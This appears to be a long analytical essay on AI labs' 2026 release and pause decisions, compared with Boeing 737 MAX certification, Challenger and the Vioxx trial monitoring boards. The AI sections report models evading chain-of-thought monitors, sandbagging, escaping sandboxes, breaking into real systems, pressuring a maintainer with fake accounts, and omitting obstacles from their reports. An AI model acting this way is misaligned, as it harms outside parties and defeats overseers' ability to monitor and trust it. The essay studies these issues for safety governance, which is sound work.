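OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. OpenAI recreated conditions like those of the Hugging Face incident, giving the models hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. With its production safeguards off, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

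The same overview reports that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection when testers told it to. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

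This weakness also reduces the value of the good results, because OpenAI reads chains of thought to find misbehaviour as well as relying on monitoring as a second layer of protection if Astra's alignment failed. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that Astra was remarkably aware of being tested and might be behaving well in order to pass. OpenAI had already responded to part of this criticism, saying that most of the evasion occurred when testers had instructed the model to evade, so it showed what Astra could do rather than what it tended to do. The distinction is fair, but a developer can measure a model's tendency to hide misbehaviour only if it can detect the hidden misbehaviour.

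Even a model that never misbehaves in 100 test runs could have a true misbehavior rate as high as about 3%. METR found about 1,200 agents communicating during the July break-in. At a 3% rate, about 36 agents in a group that size would attack.

Replacing a badly behaved model with a better-behaved one can reduce risk, and OpenAI had been selling Sol since before the break-in. But Astra was also much better at hacking. If it misbehaves half as often as Sol and each incident does three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. OpenAI partly addressed this by restricting Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and monitoring every customer task in which Astra used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the restriction would block some legitimate security work.

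### A second pause and a shelved model

On September 20, an OpenAI agent with a search task got around its training environment's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报 reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones but still paused training and evaluation of its latest models. Although the training already penalised such escapes, the company decided not to restart that run and planned to begin a new one with more alignment work.

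OpenAI announced this pause on September 25. Hours earlier, it had disclosed a review of several summer incidents in which its agents acted unexpectedly on federal websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company resumed training with stronger defences, so the pause seems to have lasted up to four weeks.

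Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also exceeded its instructions without checking back and, as Zeff had reported, was less honest than GPT-6 Astra.

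Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence because they want an agent that doesn't give up at the first error message. The same quality may lead an agent to work around a restriction instead of reporting it. If so, OpenAI could not simply remove the fault and keep the benefit, and it gave up a commercially useful improvement when it shelved the model.

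### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing criterion

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding product that substantially reduced these omissions. The safety report also describes more signs that the model detected when it was being tested.

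| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released September 3 | Shelved September 28 | Released in November |
| Main comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Staying within its authority | Better | Unacceptable to OpenAI | Better in simulated office work |
| Honesty about its work | OpenAI trained for it | Worse | Worse in two tests |
| Ease of monitoring | Worse | No public result | Worse in some tests |

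No published criterion separates the shelved model from the two that OpenAI released. The framework's levels measure capability, and GPT-6 Astra was already in the highest category when it went on sale. OpenAI's public accounts of these models also give no pass mark for the alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Jain's "bar" was a real standard, since a model failed it, but outsiders can't tell where OpenAI set it or whether it did so before seeing the results.

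The decisions fit an unwritten rule that a new model must behave at least as well overall as the one already on sale. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about the same. Such a rule would be sensible, but like xAI's comparisons with earlier versions of Grok, it would not show that the baseline model was safe. The rule is a guess from three cases, and it fits them only if "overall" allows for the exceptions in the table.

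On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write a structured case for safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, a long-term goal.

By December, OpenAI was proposing limits for the whole industry, with the first safety check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on the site ai-today.org, notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check. Based on known results, such a check would have been most awkward for GPT-6 Astra among the three Astra models, because OpenAI had reported a clear decline in how well people could monitor it and released it anyway.

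### Anthropic's case for carrying on

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. The 186-page report covers the period up to July 15, before the company first disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the main change is that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

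The report also revealed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Although the risk had risen and the measurements had become less informative, Anthropic was not committed to stopping anything, since it had removed that commitment in February.

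A few days later, Anthropic explained why it was not following OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause. OpenAI made a similar argument about its own products, saying later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Both claims may be correct for customers, but they are less reassuring about internal use, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards there to find out what its models could do.

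Anthropic's report also gives a reason to be careful about such assurances. In it, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had failed to cover some traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web found this more serious than the new misalignment rating. The gap concerned misuse, but it shows that a company can sincerely rely on a safeguard that isn't running. Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming, but the report slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. He had expected mistakes of that kind and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

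Anthropic's response also differed less from OpenAI's than it appeared to. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. If that is right, Anthropic halted part of its work but, unlike OpenAI, did not present this as a pause.

Anthropic became more critical of its models in the autumn. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged the models' behaviour in the four break-ins misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure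 its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

On October 9 Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It did not halt a model. The suspension protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less realistic, and models may find it easier to recognise that they are being tested.

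### When a model suspects a test

In November, Anthropic reported much better results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the closed environment around the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

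Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suspicion of being tested could, in principle, produce the whole improvement. Suppose a model has exactly the tendencies of Mythos 5, and leaves the sandbox in 39% of scenarios when it thinks the situation is real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 92% of scenarios, it leaves the sandbox in 39% of the remaining 8%, or 3.1% of all scenarios.

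Suspicion of being tested probably did not account for the result. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same measure, and if it was among the models that voiced suspicion less often, it achieved nearly the same result with less influence from suspicion.

A model that suspects a test may behave well in order to pass, or recklessly because it thinks no one can get hurt. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models that nothing was real, and the models attacked real companies partly because they discounted signs that the companies were real. When the UK institute replayed its scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. So nobody can be sure whether the 3.1% should be adjusted up or down, or by how much.

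This leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning in a release decision. A team can cite the fall from 39% to 3.1% if it wants to ship, or the 96% if it wants to wait. Covert observation of ordinary use would be better evidence, but a company gets much of that evidence only after releasing the model, or at least starting to use it internally.

### Why the companies halted

One explanation of the halts is that companies can make expensive decisions for safety despite commercial incentives. If so, a company will sometimes halt work because of private findings while its rivals continue, and it will lose something by doing so. OpenAI's record fits this explanation quite well. It restricted work on GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, and no outsider had complained about the model before OpenAI shelved it. OpenAI bore the costs while Anthropic continued most of its work.

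But shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI little, because its predecessor had been on sale for just 25 days and was the best model OpenAI had ever offered. In the invented example at the start, a launch was worth $0.5 billion and the harm would cost the company $2 billion, so its threshold was 25%. Suppose the break-in had raised the loss from a further scandal to $4 billion, and a minor update was worth only $0.1 billion. On financial grounds alone, OpenAI should then have released its new flagship at any risk below 12.5% but shelved the update at any risk above 2.5%.

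OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because demand for Astra was so high. A company that cannot serve all its existing customers loses less by delaying its next product.

A more cynical explanation is that companies halt only after public embarrassment. If so, halts should cluster after scandals, and equally severe findings that stay private should rarely lead to halts. The timing supports this, because all of OpenAI's 2026 halts described here came after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also released the flattering ChatGPT update despite private doubts, then withdrew it after public complaints. However, a break-in is also evidence about the model, so even an honest company would halt more readily after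 one. Embarrassment also didn't lead Anthropic to announce a pause in August. When Anthropic delayed a model at the end of November, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Finally, a halt may be useful publicity, especially for a company that is about to sell shares. If publicity is a motive, halts should be short, prominently announced and conveniently timed. OpenAI was expecting to list its shares, and Beaumont notes that news of the shelving came the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic, which called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a listing at a value of nearly $1 trillion. A company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by stopping alone.

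The details of OpenAI's halts fit the publicity explanation less well. OpenAI confirmed the news about GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal broke it, which would be an unusual way to seek publicity, although companies do sometimes leak. The company also had to tell future investors and customers that its newest model was deceptive, and it used computing power on monitoring that continued after the press coverage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards OpenAI described in November, says the company now trains models without an internet connection and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

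The record best supports a modest version of the first explanation, in which a company will halt a model for weeks if it has another recent model to sell and wants to avoid repeating a recent scandal. OpenAI's decisions suggest this, because it released the valuable GPT-6 Astra despite a known weakness and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it could more easily do without. But GPT-6.1 Astra also had worse alignment results, so a company that cared only about safety might have made the same decisions.

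## Aircraft approval by the manufacturer's own staff: the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators know much more about how Boeing approved the 737 MAX than outsiders know about why OpenAI released one model and shelved another, because OpenAI's records are private. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the regulator, airlines and others. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

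### Why the regulator delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design before a US manufacturer can sell it. The agency has a limited staff, and the engineers who understand a new design best usually work for the company that made it. For more than 50 years the FAA has therefore let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. Since 2005 the FAA has authorised whole units inside companies to do this, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization.

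The members of Boeing's unit were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but their job was to act for the FAA when judging whether a design met the rules. Most in-house safety teams at AI companies have no such duty to anyone outside the company.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation on this scale was common among US manufacturers, four of which approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. The system also had an excellent safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total.

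### How Boeing rated an MCAS failure

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise further when it was already high, and in a test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn the control column did not resist the pilot as smoothly as the rules require. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS read the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air from only one of two sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down needlessly, as happened in both crashes.

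Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by the harm they expect from it, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be.

| Rating | Expected effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margin, more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

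Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as major, according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a blog post that cites Indonesia's final accident report. Boeing's engineers rated a malfunction during a wind-up turn as hazardous, but airline pilots rarely fly that manoeuvre. Boeing concluded that a second sensor was unnecessary.

These ratings depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the malfunction and respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. An international review later found no studies to support that guidance. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot reacted in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating to catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise the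 problem in time. The rating stayed at hazardous.

A sensor that fails once in 100,000 flight hours just meets the limit for a major failure. If one crew in ten reacts too slowly, the fault destroys an aircraft every million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The rating therefore depended on the proportion of slow crews, and one of the two pilots in Boeing's test had been slow. After the crashes, the US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that the crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms a faulty sensor sets off at the same time.

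A major rating also meant less scrutiny, because manufacturers can usually skip the detailed fault analysis that the two higher ratings require, and the FAA has less reason to examine the system itself. Boeing employees also described MCAS in a way that drew less attention to it. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising its novelty could mean "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. The certification process produced 88 papers on particular features of the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

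### More power for the same software

In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, senior managers approved a stronger version of MCAS. It could act at low speeds and move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The original version had acted only if it also detected a high G-force. Boeing removed that condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could now trigger the system.

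On the morning of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

The international review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans, or an early safety assessment, to describe MCAS's low-speed function. In December 2015 an authorised representative at Boeing asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot found that the software kept undoing his adjustments, and engineers and pilots met and concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign it to deal with a faulty sensor. On the Indonesian flight that crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

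Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly. Yet Boeing had already built a more cautious version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the repaired MAX listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser as the first three safety issues.

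### The price of a higher rating

A higher rating would probably have meant a second sensor, a warning when the two disagreed, and a procedure for pilots to learn. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need no more than 16 hours of non-simulator training, such as a computer course. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million on 200 aircraft, if the FAA required simulator training. When colleagues considered adding other new alerts in 2014, a senior employee warned that more demanding training would have "very severe consequences" for the programme. The chief technical pilot later boasted that talking airlines out of simulator sessions had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

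The time at stake is harder to estimate, but closer FAA scrutiny could have delayed the MAX while Airbus, which had launched its competing A320neo first, was taking orders. Boeing also gave Teal company shares after the MAX's first flight, partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule.

### The 2016 survey

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group said it had happened more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role. The House committee obtained the results from a whistleblower.

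In the survey, about 200 people whose job was to judge Boeing's designs for the government felt that Boeing had put undue pressure on them, though people differ in what they call undue. The survey covered representatives in general, and it does not show that anyone pressured the people who rated MCAS or that pressure changed any approval.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that competition never took priority over safety and that 97% of survey respondents understood how to report undue pressure. His chief engineer said that Boeing trained managers in how to treat the representatives and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response to the survey. Knowing how to report pressure helps only if reporting it is safe, and whether it was safe later came into question.

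The FAA was under pressure too, and a regulator can come to treat a company's schedule as its own even without a financial stake in the company. In a 2020 survey of FAA certification staff, 56% said there was too much outside influence on the agency, and 54% thought it delegated work inappropriately. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables.

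### What Boeing and the FAA said

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system, described it as new, and disclosed its wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the stronger version in flight tests. The committee accepts much of this but objects that Boeing played down the system and said nothing about the test pilot's slow response. Boeing cited that response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

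A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. If that is right, a company could follow the approval process and still not give the regulator the most important test result. The FAA responded to the House report by saying that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs" but that it welcomed the scrutiny (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*).

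AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes that Boeing was under financial pressure at all, since its annual profit rose from about $3.3 billion to just over $5 billion while it developed the aircraft. But the committee did not claim that Boeing was desperate for money, and even a profitable company wants to avoid giving a discount or losing orders to Airbus.

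### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept delegation but tightened it where it had failed. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve the individual members of delegated units, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere with those members' work. The FAA may no longer reward its own staff for meeting certification deadlines.

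The law also required a review by an expert panel, which came out in February 2024, seven weeks after a door plug, the cover for an unused exit, blew off a MAX in flight. Koenig (2024) reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers, and that employees who check aircraft for the FAA doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Some told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024).

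Boeing had reorganised the unit, and the panel thought the new structure was better. But according to a summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), three years after the reform Boeing could still use salaries and layoff rankings to retaliate against the people who judged its designs. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

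The door-plug accident itself is weaker evidence about the reform, because the failure was in manufacturing and not in design approval, as it was with MCAS. Workers had left out the bolts securing the plug, and in 2025 federal investigators blamed Boeing's factory training and supervision, along with poor FAA oversight. Later that year the FAA let Boeing resume some final safety checks on new aircraft, in alternate weeks.

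### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation for this kind of failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. After years in the archives, Vaughan concluded that the cause was, in her own summary, "mistake, not misconduct". She had expected to find misconduct because NASA was behind schedule and had kept flying with a known flaw, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan 1998) calls the explanation she had expected the "amoral calculator" theory, in which a decision-maker weighs costs and benefits and does wrong out of self-interest.

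The flaw was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings. When rings came back scorched, they analysed the damage, found that some safety margin remained, and classed it as an acceptable risk. They judged later damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary by a US health agency, notes that she also blamed the failure to share knowledge between parts of the organisation.

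A standard can shift a long way like this without anyone deciding to change it. If a team accepts any result up to 20% worse than the last one it accepted, then after five steps it may accept damage about two and a half times as bad as at the start (1.2^5). Past success makes this easier, though it can be weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger, but even if each flight had a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38% (0.96^24).

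The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold might stiffen the rings. They could not prove it, partly because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the presidential commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. This supports Vaughan's view that people acting in good faith misread the evidence. But the company's managers overruled their engineers after NASA, their customer, objected to a delay, and one manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan argues that the pressure had become part of how everyone worked, so people could give in to it while believing they were following the rules.

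Much of the MAX story fits her account. Boeing's engineers copied the ten-second result from one document to the next for three years, until an alarming finding had become routine text. Teal did not know what his own engineers knew, and the FAA received information in fragments. The 2013 minutes fit less well, because they record a deliberate plan to avoid scrutiny. The people at that meeting may have believed that MCAS was safe, in which case they were trying to save money on paperwork and did not think they were risking lives.

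Boeing's losses also suggest that it misjudged the risk. The grounding cost it roughly $20 billion. If avoiding a second sensor and simulator training was worth $2 billion, including the value of an earlier launch, then even a manager who cared only about money would have fixed MCAS if they had known that the risk of such a disaster was above 10%. Two crashes within two years of the aircraft entering service suggest that the risk was much higher.

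If Vaughan is right, removing the financial motive would not be enough. NASA made no profit from Challenger, and in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after growing used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the craft. Outside reviewers would help partly because the company doesn't pay them, but also because they weren't in the earlier meetings where people agreed to one exception after another. They would lose that second advantage if they stayed for years. Comparing each result with the original limit, as well as with the last result that passed, would also help.

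The unwritten rule that seems to fit OpenAI's 2026 releases is vulnerable to the same drift. Several small declines in how easily people can monitor the models could add up to a large one, even at a developer that had no products to sell.

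## The Vioxx trials and independent monitoring boards in medicine

Medical researchers guard against this kind of drift by deciding, before a large trial begins, which results would make them stop it, and by asking people outside the company to watch the results. These safeguards failed in one trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx and worked in a later one. In the first trial, the monitors saw an excess of heart problems and let the trial continue. Almost five years later, the second trial's monitors recommended stopping it, and Merck took the drug off the market about a week afterwards.

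### What a monitoring board does

A data and safety monitoring board is a small group of doctors and statisticians who examine a trial's results while the trial is running. They advise the sponsor, usually the company paying for the trial, whether to continue, change or stop it. The idea dates from 1967, when advisers to the US National Heart Institute argued that people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively. Drug companies began using these boards widely in the 1990s.

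The sponsor usually chooses the board's members and pays them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes boards as "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" and recommends that members have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a proposed replacement that the FDA still listed as a draft in July 2026, also advises against appointing people with strong opinions about the treatment.

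A board's power comes mostly from seeing data that others can't. In many large trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is taking which drug. The sponsor can see how many patients have had heart attacks, but only the board and its statistician can see the numbers for each drug. In Merck's first trial, 24 of about 8,000 patients had heart attacks. That total need not be alarming, but 20 of those patients were taking Vioxx and four were taking the other drug.

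The sponsor makes the final decision, but it would find it hard to reject a recommendation to stop. It has not seen the comparison, so it has little basis for disagreeing. It must also investigate whether it has to report the finding to the FDA, which can ask for the board's records after the trial. A sponsor that overruled its board would leave a record of this for regulators and injured patients' lawyers.

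### Stopping boundaries

Researchers often treat a difference between two drugs as real if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below 5%. This standard works for a single look at the data. If a board applies it at five evenly spaced looks, two equally good drugs have a 14% chance of appearing to differ at least once, and with ten looks the chance is 19%. A company that retests a model until it passes exploits the same effect.

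A stopping boundary corrects for this by setting in advance how strong the evidence must be at each look. The table shows the p-value needed to stop a trial with five looks.

| Look | No correction | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 (final) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
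| Overall false-alarm rate | 14% | Just over 5% | 5% |

The Haybittle-Peto rule requires very strong evidence to stop a trial at any early look at the data and keeps the usual standard for the final look. Four early looks, each with a significance threshold of 0.1%, add at most 0.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts out much stricter and relaxes as data accumulate, because early results swing widely. The difference needed to stop at look *k* of five is 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Under this rule, a p-value of 0.01 would stop a trial at the fourth look but not at the second.

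Researchers use these rules mainly to avoid declaring success too early. Boards usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm, and the FDA endorses this. Researchers can retest a good drug if a board stops its trial by mistake, but letting a harmful drug's trial continue hurts volunteers. The FDA allows for an exception when a drug also seems to be working, because the board may then need a more precise measure of the harm to weigh against the benefit. Boundaries are only guides, and the FDA expects boards to use their own judgment when a result crosses one.

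### What the VIGOR board saw

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. Its sales reached $2 billion a year, according to Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009). The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a 2022 review, reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut.

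Merck also had reason to monitor patients for heart problems. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that some Merck scientists had worried since early in the drug's development that it might upset the balance between two substances that control clotting. A Merck-sponsored study in 1996–97 found that Vioxx cut traces of the substance that protects against clots in urine by about half, and the academics who ran the study softened their interpretation at Merck's request. Krumholz and colleagues had worked on lawsuits against Merck at the plaintiffs' request, which gave them access to internal documents but put them on one side of the dispute.

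Despite those worries, VIGOR had no stopping rule for cardiovascular harm. NPR later reported that the board learned in November 1999 that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the drugs were equally risky, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. That would have met even the Haybittle-Peto standard, which is meant for claims of success. Boards compare many kinds of side effect, which makes chance differences more likely, but even with 20 unrelated comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is only 2%.

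The board let the trial continue. It later told NPR that it could not determine whether Vioxx was causing the difference, naproxen was protecting the heart as aspirin does, or both. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not settle the question. Curt Furberg, a professor at Wake Forest University, pointed out that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart.

The cause mattered less to the patients than the board's answer suggests. Even if naproxen was protecting the heart, patients on Vioxx were having heart attacks they might have avoided on naproxen. The board's best defence is the FDA's exception, since Vioxx was also preventing serious gut problems, which can be fatal. But nobody had decided beforehand how many heart attacks that benefit would justify.

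### The cut-off date and the chair's ties to Merck

At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's report at length, describes what followed. Merck wanted to wait. When the board's chair, Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed to analyse only the heart problems reported up to one month before the trial ended. Weinblatt agreed, and Merck kept counting stomach problems until the trial ended.

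Merck left three heart attacks out of the article it published with academic co-authors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All three were in patients on Vioxx and happened after the cutoff for counting cardiovascular events. The journal's editors recalculated the results in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk |
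|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All patients, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| The same patients, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

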